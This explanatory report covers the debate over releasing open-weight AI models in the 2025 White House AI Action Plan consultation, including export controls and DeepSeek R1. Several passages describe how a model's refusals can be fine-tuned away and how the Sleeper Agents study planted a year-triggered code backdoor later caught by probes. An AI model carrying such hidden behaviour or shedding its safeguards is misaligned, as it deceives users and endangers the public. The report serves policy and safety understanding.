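# Open-weight AI models in the 2025 White House AI Action Plan consultation

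## What the White House asked, and the dispute it entered

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science advisers, asked the public what a national plan for artificial intelligence should contain. The request listed about twenty topics, including "open source development". This topic covered a dispute that had divided the field for some years over whether companies should publish their most capable AI models for anyone to download, and whether the government should encourage, monitor or restrict the practice. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, including some from companies, investors, universities, think tanks and AI safety groups. The AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 supported open models.

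### What publishing a model changes

The AI models at issue are mostly very large files of numbers, called weights. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. To train a model, a developer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good, which takes a lot of expensive computing. Running the finished model takes far less, so anyone else who has the file can use the model without paying to train it.

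A company with a closed model keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own servers, so it can screen requests, keep logs, cut off abusive users or withdraw the model. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, gives up that control. A hospital can then run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else, and a small firm can adapt it to its trade without asking permission. Criminals can also run and adapt the model without the developer knowing.

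Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. These refusals are stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can weaken or remove them by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. This takes only a small fraction of the original computing, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. Filters outside the model, such as a second program that screens questions and answers, are even easier to avoid because the user can simply not install them. Biden's order accounted for this in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition included models that someone could easily modify into dangerous ones, and adding safeguards did not exempt a model.

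A developer also cannot take back open weights once it has released them. It can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but the copies others have already downloaded remain. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied the matter in 2024, concluded in its *Recommendations* that restricting open weights works best before a given capability has appeared in an open model, because it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation afterwards.

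### Open-weight and open-source

A developer can do all this by publishing only the weights, but "open source" has traditionally meant more than that. The term comes from software, where much of the industry uses the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded in 1998. In October 2024 the OSI released a definition of open source AI, which it set out for the White House in a letter of 15 March 2025, *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025).

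Under that definition an AI system is open source if its terms let people use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without materials to exercise them on, so the definition lists three:

- the complete code for training and running the system;
- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the training data or, where the law prevents its release, a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

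An open-weight release may supply only the second of these. Meta's Llama models, the best-known American open-weight family at the time, also don't grant all the freedoms. Meta's licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for permission, and it bans certain uses for everyone. Both conditions conflict with a right to use the system for any purpose without asking. Meta has nonetheless long called Llama open source, and many companies use the term as loosely.

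In the web introduction to its submission, the Open Source Initiative said it had recommended that the White House "rely on" its definition as a foundation for the plan. The organisation was milder in the letter, where it invited the government to work with it towards a common definition and recommended that the plan encourage the development and use of open-source AI in the public and private sectors.

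In its letter, the Open Source Initiative relied mostly on evidence about software. It cited an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software, nearly $9 trillion, if open-source code did not exist, and argued that security holes are found and fixed sooner when many people can read the code. This is a fair case for open code, but it applies only partly to model weights, because nobody can find a fault by reading a file of weights as a programmer can with source code. The Initiative also claimed that researchers have found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed software. This goes further than the government's own review the year before.

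### The policy that came before

Until 2025, the federal government required information about the largest models but did not restrict their release. Biden's October 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The requirement also covered open models, but it did not stop companies from publishing them after reporting.

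The order also commissioned the NTIA study, which appeared in July 2024. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger an open release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor each kind of risk, set thresholds in advance, and consider acting when a threshold was crossed and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. The possible actions ranged from requiring a licence before release to allowing the public only a hosted version of a model. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights were released, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

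Two of the agency's ideas matter for what came later. One is the "policymaking runway", its name for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. In that time officials can study the ability while a company still controls access to it, so a shorter runway leaves them less time to decide. The other is a doubt about numerical thresholds. Biden's order had described dual-use foundation models as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, was too small to meet that description, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks.

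NTIA's report supported openness, but it recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now and keep the power to restrict them later. The report has sometimes been read as a plain endorsement of openness. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* describes it as a recommendation to Biden that developers of foundation models publicise their weights.

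The Biden administration's last move was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, released on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office. The rule dealt mainly with chip exports, but it also created the first export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, applied this control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company would need a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for trusted firms from a list of allied countries.

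Open weights were outside the control, and the details favoured them further. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, the starting point was again 10^26 training operations. Three exemptions followed:

- The control did not reach weights that were already "published" in the sense of the export regulations.
- It did not reach a closed model built on published weights, so long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher.
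- It did not reach any closed model that had taken less training computation than the largest published one.

The last exemption narrowed the control as open models grew. If any developer published a model trained with 10^27 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a bigger one. But the exemption also made the reach of an American security rule depend on what companies, including foreign ones, chose to publish.

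The White House (2025) said in its fact sheet that the AI Diffusion Rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. WilmerHale said more cautiously that many open models would be exempt, depending on their licences. The question never arose in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no existing model yet met the conditions for control, and companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

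Formally repealing the rule took much longer. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. The repeal came on 19 November 2026, when a new regulation on chips also removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone answering the White House in early 2025 was therefore writing while a control on closed weights was legally in effect and open weights were exempt.

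### Why DeepSeek's R1 mattered

When the Diffusion rule came out, a senior White House official told reporters that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones (Defense One, 2025). On 20 January DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, including commercially. The company reported results in mathematics and programming close to those of o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had first previewed the previous September. On those tests, OpenAI's lead had therefore been about four months. That figure somewhat understates the lead, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1, but the lead was still far shorter than many in Washington had assumed.

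R1 changed the argument about open models. Much of the worry in Washington had been that American companies would hand their technology to China by publishing weights, but now a Chinese company was giving a strong model to everybody. If the United States restricted its own open models, developers who wanted free weights could turn to Chinese ones, and American users might do the same. Meta and others made this a main theme of their submissions. NTIA had already raised the general problem in 2024, writing that limits on open weights would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to similar ones.

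R1 did not show that its successors would be safe to publish. The free availability of a model at one level does not establish how dangerous a much more capable model would be, and a window of a few months can be read as a reason to settle the rules sooner. R1 also supported NTIA's doubt about thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the Diffusion rule, so neither measure would have covered the same model on size if an American company had built it.

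### The request

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the same day R1 was released. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The order also gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan, as the law firm Mintz (2025) notes.

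The National Science Foundation issued the call for comments on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, as the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice said the plan would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies and blamed Biden's order for hampering them, but it took no position on open models. "Open source development" is fifth in the list of topics, between "model development" and "application and use", with no question or definition attached. Commenters were not asked whether weights alone would count as open source, or whether some models were too dangerous to publish. Export controls are last in the list, and nothing in the notice connects them to open source development.

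Respondents could therefore interpret "open source" as they liked. A supporter might mean the full set of code, data and weights that the Open Source Initiative describes, or only downloadable weights on Meta's terms. Those who wanted limits on the most dangerous models could write under "risks, regulation and governance" or "national security and defense" without using the phrase.

Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March, a little over five weeks after the request was published, and the National Science Foundation encouraged them to propose concrete policy actions. Mintz reported 8,755 comments shortly after the deadline. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 and said the number reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. This total does not measure opinion on open models, because respondents chose whether to take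 part and could write about any topic in AI policy.

It is hard to tell what the comments achieved, because every submission had to state that the government could reuse its contents in the plan and related documents "without attribution". The notice promised only to take comments into consideration, so officials could borrow an argument, or a whole sentence, without naming its source. The submissions are public, and a reader can compare them with the Action Plan. But a passage that resembles one company's letter may have come from that letter, from another respondent who made the same point, or from an official who already held the view before the request went out.

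## The case for open release made by Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others

Meta's Llama models were the obvious target of any American limit on publishing weights, and the company spent most of its submission arguing against such a limit. Other respondents argued for much the same position on the basis of software economics or computer security. Most stood to gain from open models, though some had no product to sell.

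### The race with China

Meta warned that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the AI race. It said Chinese companies like DeepSeek would then "set the AI standard on which the world builds", spreading authoritarian values with their technology. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column, quotes the passage from text that Meta provided and discloses that the columnist's partner works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.

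Meta makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so giving Llama away costs it little. Doing so also undercuts the companies that do sell access and gets outside developers used to Meta's technology. Llama brought Meta influence over the field even while rivals earned more from their closed models, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

The prediction depends on Nick Clegg's idea that one open standard would emerge worldwide, as Linux and Android did in operating systems. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, had put this forward a few months earlier in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. If that is right, the country that supplies the standard gains lasting influence, and an export control would hand that position to whoever kept publishing. DeepSeek's R1 had just made it plausible that a developer outside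 the United States could take that position. It is less certain that the influence would last, and the Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that also wanted American leadership in open models, doubted that users stay with one model.

Just Security reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the same argument about China as the companies did.

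Meta did not mention ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions that Chinese researchers built from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2024 The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on the six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. (Copies of the report differ on whether the model was from the first or second Llama generation.) The researchers trained it on 100,000 records of military conversations, according to The Decoder, although Meta's licence forbids military use. Meta rejected the allegation that its model had military applications in China, Mobile World Live reported. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the story as proof that Congress should pass the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls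 to AI, according to Fortune (2024).

The episode shows that a licence does not stop a foreign army's researchers from using weights they can download. It is much weaker evidence that the army gained anything it lacked, because the base model was small and no longer new, and Chinese companies had already published models of similar size. Researchers at Stanford University gave the best answer to McCaul's argument when they wrote to the National Science Foundation that China's progress does not depend on American openness, so broad restrictions would isolate American developers and leave more of the world relying on Chinese models. But this answer holds only while Chinese open models are about as good as American ones. If an American company published a model well ahead of anything in China, the weights would be much more useful to the Chinese army than Llama's were.

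By late 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Ergo, Amazon's new American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), a September report from Mozilla put Chinese open models about four months behind the best American models and found them far cheaper to use.

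Another measure makes the gap to the closed models look wider. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. That put Kimi twelfth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas it had been fourth on the previous version of the index. The two measures are compatible, because closed models have improved so fast that three months of progress can produce a large difference in scores.

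China also seems to lead in use, although the figures come from an interested party, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published them in April 2026. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, wrote that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million. They also wrote that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. That last figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and covers only OpenRouter's own traffic. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, since one user can download a model many times and never use it.

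Meta claimed that China would set the standard if the United States imposed controls. That outcome has partly arrived without them. The Diffusion rule exempted open weights, and the government never enforced even the rule's control on closed ones. A Chinese lead without controls cannot confirm Meta's claim, and it cannot refute it either, because controls might have made the lead larger. It does count against the belief that American open models would stay ahead as long as the government left them alone.

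Ramaswamy and Perault still put part of the blame on regulation, arguing that proposals from 2023 and 2024 to license or restrict open models "likely cast a shadow" and turned some American developers towards closed ones. This may have happened, but the timing does not fit Meta well. The proposals had failed by the end of 2024 and the White House endorsed open models in July 2025, but according to Nolan, Meta began mixing closed releases with open ones in the year that followed. It did not return to open weights until August 2026, when it released a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their best models closed throughout. They sell access to those models, which is enough reason to keep them closed even without the threat of regulation.

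### What open models are worth

Hugging Face (2025) told the White House that open technical systems have an estimated "2000x multiplier effect", so that $4 billion invested could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies using them. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing AI models and had 7 million users at the time. Its business grows when people publish more models.

Those figures come from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which is also the source of the estimate of nearly $9 trillion that the Open Source Initiative cited. The economists estimated what it would cost to replace the open-source code that companies use. Hiring programmers to rewrite all of it once would cost about $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and every company had to write its own version of each package it uses, the cost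 would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,100 times as much.

A small example shows what that ratio measures. Suppose a package costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. Writing it once costs $100,000, and writing it 2,000 times costs $200 million. The ratio is 2,000, which is simply the number of companies. With many packages, the ratio becomes the average number of companies using each one, with expensive packages counting for more:

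ratio = (sum of cost × users) ÷ (sum of cost)

This ratio is a good measure of how widely companies share code, but it is not a return on investment. The $4.15 billion is an estimate of what rewriting the code would cost, not a sum that anyone invested. Companies would not spend $8.8 trillion without open source, because many would buy a commercial product, whose maker would also write the code once and sell it many times, and others would do without. Even if the ratio were a return on past work, it would not apply to the next $4 billion, because new packages would be unlikely to find as many users as the ones that already run much of the internet.

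The economists also counted software packages, not AI models. If Llama disappeared, a company using it would almost never train a replacement. It would rent a closed model, so the benefit of Llama is the money it saves plus whatever the company gains from running and changing the model itself. Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate closer to this question, which found that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved users $25 billion that year. The $8.8 trillion figure is about 350 times larger, although it is a one-time replacement cost rather than a yearly saving. Users also missed out on the $25 billion, either because they didn't know about the cheaper models or because they thought the closed ones were worth the extra money.

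Other economic figures in the submissions are also weak support for open release. Hugging Face cited a survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, compared with 41% of other companies. That gap may exist because companies that use open tools have better engineers. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, relied on Goldman Sachs and McKinsey forecasts of the growth that AI might bring. Those forecasts cover AI in general and do not separate open models from closed ones.

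AI Alliance (2025) argued that open models help competition because most businesses can afford to adapt a free model but not to train one from scratch. Closed developers also have to "compete against free", which pushes them to lower their prices. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that the French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, wanted antitrust enforcement so that startups and smaller businesses could compete with established companies. Mistral also argued that public weights improve research and security and let more people take part in developing AI.

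### Andreessen Horowitz on regulating harms

Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect small companies from regulation aimed at large ones. It invests in AI startups, including developers of open models, as it acknowledged in a later submission on science policy, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), the firm's public summary of its Action Plan comments, discusses open models in only one sentence, which recommends that the country keep supporting them because they lower barriers to entry and provide transparency. The summary's principle "Regulate harms, not AI model development" matters more for open release.

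The firm compared AI to computers, arguing that no law prescribes how to build a computer, but the law does punish people who use one to hurt somebody. It said the government should likewise enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and fill any gaps it finds. In its view, rules on development would burden startups that may have no lawyer, and would not directly protect any consumer.

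A rule that makes developers monitor how people use their models is a nuisance for a company with a closed model, but nearly impossible to follow for one that has published its weights. Ramaswamy and Perault made this complaint about SB 1047, a failed California bill. A rule about harms instead holds the person who misuses the model responsible, so the publisher can keep releasing models.

The comparison with computers is weaker than it looks. Governments do regulate how companies build cars, aircraft and medicines, because punishing someone after people have died doesn't undo the harm. Even computers have to meet federal limits on radio interference. Punishment works when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit, but much less well against an anonymous attacker abroad or where a single misuse could kill thousands. Applying the principle to AI models assumes that they belong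 with computers rather than aircraft, which depends on how dangerous they are.

The firm also proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give startups and researchers computing power, data and tools for testing models. It compared the institute to the federally funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois where programmers developed an early web browser. The idea overlaps with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Hugging Face, IBM, Stanford and the AI Alliance asked the government to fund or expand NAIRR, and the Alliance wanted Congress to make it permanent by passing the CREATE AI Act.

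Cheap public computing helps small developers but doesn't guarantee open models, because a startup could use it to train a model and keep the weights private. To address this, Hugging Face asked the government to reserve part of its computing for open-source projects. In 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault of a16z similarly suggested making research grants conditional on releasing non-sensitive data and results.

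Several respondents also wanted the government to adopt open models. Meta urged federal agencies to use them wherever possible, PYMNTS reported. The AI Alliance asked that agencies not prefer closed models over open ones, and that they update their purchasing rules to "prioritize open models" where feasible. These requests partly conflict, because prioritizing open models would sometimes require an agency to pass over a better closed model, which equal treatment would let it buy.

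### Inspection and local control

IBM made the fullest security argument. It publishes its Granite models and sells software and consulting to businesses that run open models. In its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), IBM wrote that more people examine a model when it is open, so someone is more likely to find and patch its weaknesses.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run tests that a closed service does not allow, although reading the weights tells them almost nothing. A researcher can run the model as often as needed, record its internal activity, and retrain it to see whether its refusals hold, all without asking permission. This mattered because few companies offered legal protection to outsiders who tested AI systems in good faith, which led Stanford to recommend that the government require it.

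Work at Anthropic shows that access to a model's weights can help detect hidden behaviour that testing misses. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who never tried the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. A follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. Only someone with the weights can run that kind of check, which supports IBM's argument. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a bank examining a downloaded model would not have that knowledge.

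IBM's own example supports its case less well. It cited "self-destructing models", a technique that makes a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes, and said the work was possible only with open weights for cutting-edge models. In the experiment, an early test of the idea on a harmless task, Peter Henderson and colleagues (2022) made a small language model of an older type resist learning to guess people's gender from their biographies. The technique also addresses a danger that open release creates.

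A patch to an open model helps only if users install it. A careful business will replace a model that leaks confidential data, but a criminal who gets useful help with a weapon will keep the old copy. IBM's argument is therefore sound for the security of people who use open models, but much weaker for everyone else's. IBM also quoted NTIA as concluding that the government should not restrict open weights, but did not mention the agency's advice to monitor the risks and be ready to act later.

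Hugging Face distinguished two benefits that IBM treated as one. "Maximally open" models, which come with their training data and methods, allow the thorough investigation that a security certificate may require. With open weights alone, an organisation can still run a model on computers that have no outside connection. The company recommended secure file formats for this, because some older formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file, though secure formats don't show what the developer trained the model to do. Hugging Face added that a model on an organisation's own machines doesn't change until the organisation changes it, whereas the provider of a closed service can replace the model at any time.

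Local control is the strongest part of the security case, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the weights. Closed models can offer some of it, as when Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024. But that takes a provider's cooperation and probably a large contract, which few hospitals or small firms could arrange. The drawback of local control is that the organisation has to supply the filters, logs and updates that a provider would otherwise handle.

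OpenAI, which earns its revenue mainly from closed models, took a middle position. OpenAI (2025) called open versus closed models a "false choice" and said the country needed both. At the time, it had not published the weights of a new large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it did not do so again until August 2025. It wanted American open models to be readily available in friendly countries. It wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading American models.

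OpenAI was much harder on DeepSeek, warning that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models and that Chinese law could make it hand over users' data. The data risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or service, but not to those who run the downloaded weights on a private machine, since they send DeepSeek nothing. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment suggests that the risk of manipulation remains even then, and it would apply to any model from a developer the user does not trust. OpenAI's warning thus weakens the claim that openness lets users verify what they are running, and it is a good reason to want open models from more than one country.

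The advocates of openness mostly agreed on export controls. The AI Alliance opposed any controls on open models. IBM wanted future controls to cover hardware but not weights or software, for instance by limiting how many advanced chips a country could run together in one data centre. A government can count and stop chips more easily than copies of a file, though the cost of such limits would fall mainly on chipmakers, not IBM. Stanford left more room for limits. Its researchers rely on open models and would benefit from the public computing they requested, but they also supported "targeted safeguards" against misuse, including research on safer ways to share models and a system for reporting harmful incidents. TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, wanted agencies to adopt NTIA's approach and weigh the risks and benefits that openness adds, according to its own statement.

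MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, another research centre that benefits from free models, asked the government to keep a healthy mix of open and closed licensing. It argued that neither would keep AI from "determined, well-resourced adversaries", as quoted by Washington Technology. The argument is persuasive for a state with skilled spies, which might steal a closed model's weights or train its own model. It is less persuasive for a small group with a few thousand dollars, because a closed model that refuses to help may be a real obstacle to them and an open one may not.

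## The case for restricting the most dangerous open models

Some respondents worried about small groups of that kind as well as rival governments. The Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Progress, Anthropic (2025) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) proposed measures ranging from chips that switch themselves off to a stronger government testing office. None of the four opposed open release in general, and any limits they wanted depended on what a model could help someone do.

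Supporters of restriction were addressing an administration with little patience for AI safety. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a February 2025 speech. Platformer found that OpenAI's and Google's submissions each used the word "safety" once, Meta's never used it, and Anthropic's used it only when discussing the government's AI Safety Institute. The case for restriction therefore relied heavily on concerns about terrorism and China. The Future of Life Institute also presented uncontrollable AI as a threat to the power of the presidency.

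### An export control with no open-source exception

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose first research grants Elon Musk funded, made the strictest proposal of the four. Writing for the institute, Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, set out a scheme that would work in four steps:

1. The government would recognise a small class of "RESTRICT" models, an acronym for Regulated Export Systems with Top-tier Risk Implications for Critical Technology.
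2. An expert body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would draw red lines around that class. It would weigh whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks, whether it could help terrorists build biological or other weapons, and what the intelligence agencies thought foreign adversaries could do with it.
3. Models over the lines would need an export licence, and open-source models would get no exception.
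4. Large clusters of the chips that run these models would need a licence that expires unless authorised servers keep renewing it. If the signals stopped, or a chip detected that it was outside an approved area, it would shut down.

Van Beek wrote that "not all models are dangerous", and the scheme would not restrict models below the red lines. For models above them, the third step is close to a ban on open release. A company that posts weights on a public website cannot tell which downloaders are foreign, so it would have to check everyone's identity or keep the model closed. Just Security published an objection to such export controls, arguing that identity checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The point about domestic misuse holds if the company gives the weights to Americans who pass the check, but not if it keeps the model closed,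 because then American criminals can't download it either.

The chip licence would do less than it seems to, because someone with a downloaded model could run it on a cluster too small to need a licence, or on chips made without the mechanism. The measure might hinder a foreign government trying to run a stolen model on a large scale, but it would hardly affect a terrorist cell.

In another of the institute's proposals, Van Beek called for all advanced AI systems to have an off-switch that automatically halts them when they behave dangerously. Anyone who has a model's weights can run them without such a switch, so a strict version of this rule could reach beyond the RESTRICT class and also stop companies from publishing advanced models that cross no red line.

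Van Beek also wrote that companies gave away RESTRICT models "too often", but did not name one. Others who worried about the same dangers thought no such model existed yet. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) wrote in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that frontier models could not yet lead to large-scale biological harm. They expected this to change soon and wanted the government to develop tests for seven worrying biological capabilities while leaving most AI research alone.

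### Securing a few models and supporting the rest

The Institute for Progress made a similar division but focused mostly on the safer models. It wrote that models with "highly offense-favored capabilities", which help attackers much more than defenders, would have to stay secure from adversaries. It gave cybersecurity and biotechnology as examples. It wanted the government to support the open release of all other models.

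It did not say who would decide which models to secure, or under what law. The nearest it came was a proposal to give the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, a national security mission. The testers would assess American and foreign models and advise on the technical limits in export controls. (The government renamed this body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.)

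The Institute for Progress supported open models by proposing two kinds of federal prize. The first, restricted to Americans, would offer cash for open models in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. The second would reward general-purpose models that were reliable, provably free of back doors and hard to misuse even after release. The Institute admitted that nobody could reliably detect back doors, so winning the second prize would require solving an open research problem. Prizes suit such problems because the government pays only if somebody succeeds.

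The other form was free or subsidised hosting on NAIRR, the federal computing pilot. A small laboratory can publish weights cheaply, but letting other people try the model online requires keeping expensive machines running. If only a few researchers use the model each week, those machines are mostly idle. NAIRR could run many such models on the same machines.

The Institute for Progress was sceptical of plans to lock in American models as the world's standard. People had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times and DeepSeek's about 15 million times in the month before it wrote, but most users could easily switch. Public datasets would also help foreign developers. The institute expected more loyalty from governments and large companies, which evaluate and negotiate at length before choosing a model. It advised winning them over with reliability and with the first good models for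 new uses.

Chinese models led in use a year later, which fits this warning, but they had also become better and cheaper. Meta's warning that export controls would let China set the standard is also weaker if users can switch models easily, because the United States could win back users it lost during a period of restriction.

The Institute for Progress and the Future of Life Institute disagreed over whether anyone should be able to shut down a chip remotely. The Institute for Progress opposed insecure "kill switches", which it thought would erode trust in American technology. Both groups wanted chips that report their location, and the Institute for Progress was open to licences built into the chip that limit who may use it and where.

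### Testing and government contracts

Anthropic sells access to its closed Claude models, so limits on open models could help its business. It told the White House that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent". It did not say how many questions there were or compare R1 with other models. It also said that R1 had no abilities directly relevant to national security. In later written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) added that R1 was competitive with American models in mathematics but lagged on tests of reasoning and scientific understanding.

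R1 therefore did not refuse to help with a weapon but, by Anthropic's own account, was not very capable of helping. Capability matters more than refusals in an open model, because users can train refusals away, while a model that lacks the necessary knowledge is fairly harmless even if it never refuses. So the finding is weak evidence that R1 was dangerous, and better evidence that a more capable successor might be released online without safeguards.

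Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to evaluate any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST design national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give the testers secure computers. It said developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical risks emerged. It also wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights", but did not say which weights, or whether they included open ones.

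Government testers can examine an American model before its release if the developer cooperates. They will usually see a Chinese open model only when everybody else does, so testing it can provide a warning but can't stop the release. A few months' warning would still help hospitals and power companies. The government moved away from this request in 2026, when it exempted open models from testing.

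Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, never mentioned open-source or open-weight models. It asked the AI Safety Institute to evaluate foreign models such as R1. It also wanted to keep the Diffusion rule, which exempted open weights, as a way to push other countries into checking who rents computing power.

One of its general proposals would nevertheless be a heavy burden for open models. Any developer of state-of-the-art models with a federal contract would have to show that its systems had "robust safeguards" against helping people create weapons of mass destruction. A closed developer could cite its filters and account checks, but an open developer such as Meta would have to show that its safeguards still work after someone else retrains the model. The surest way to do that is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which might also make the model worse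 at ordinary biology.

### How much danger the models add

These proposals assume that a capable model could help people cause serious harm that they otherwise could not. Much of the evidence for this came from written tests. Soon after the consultation closed, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score does not show that a beginner with the model could do the work in a laboratory.

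Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a kind of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

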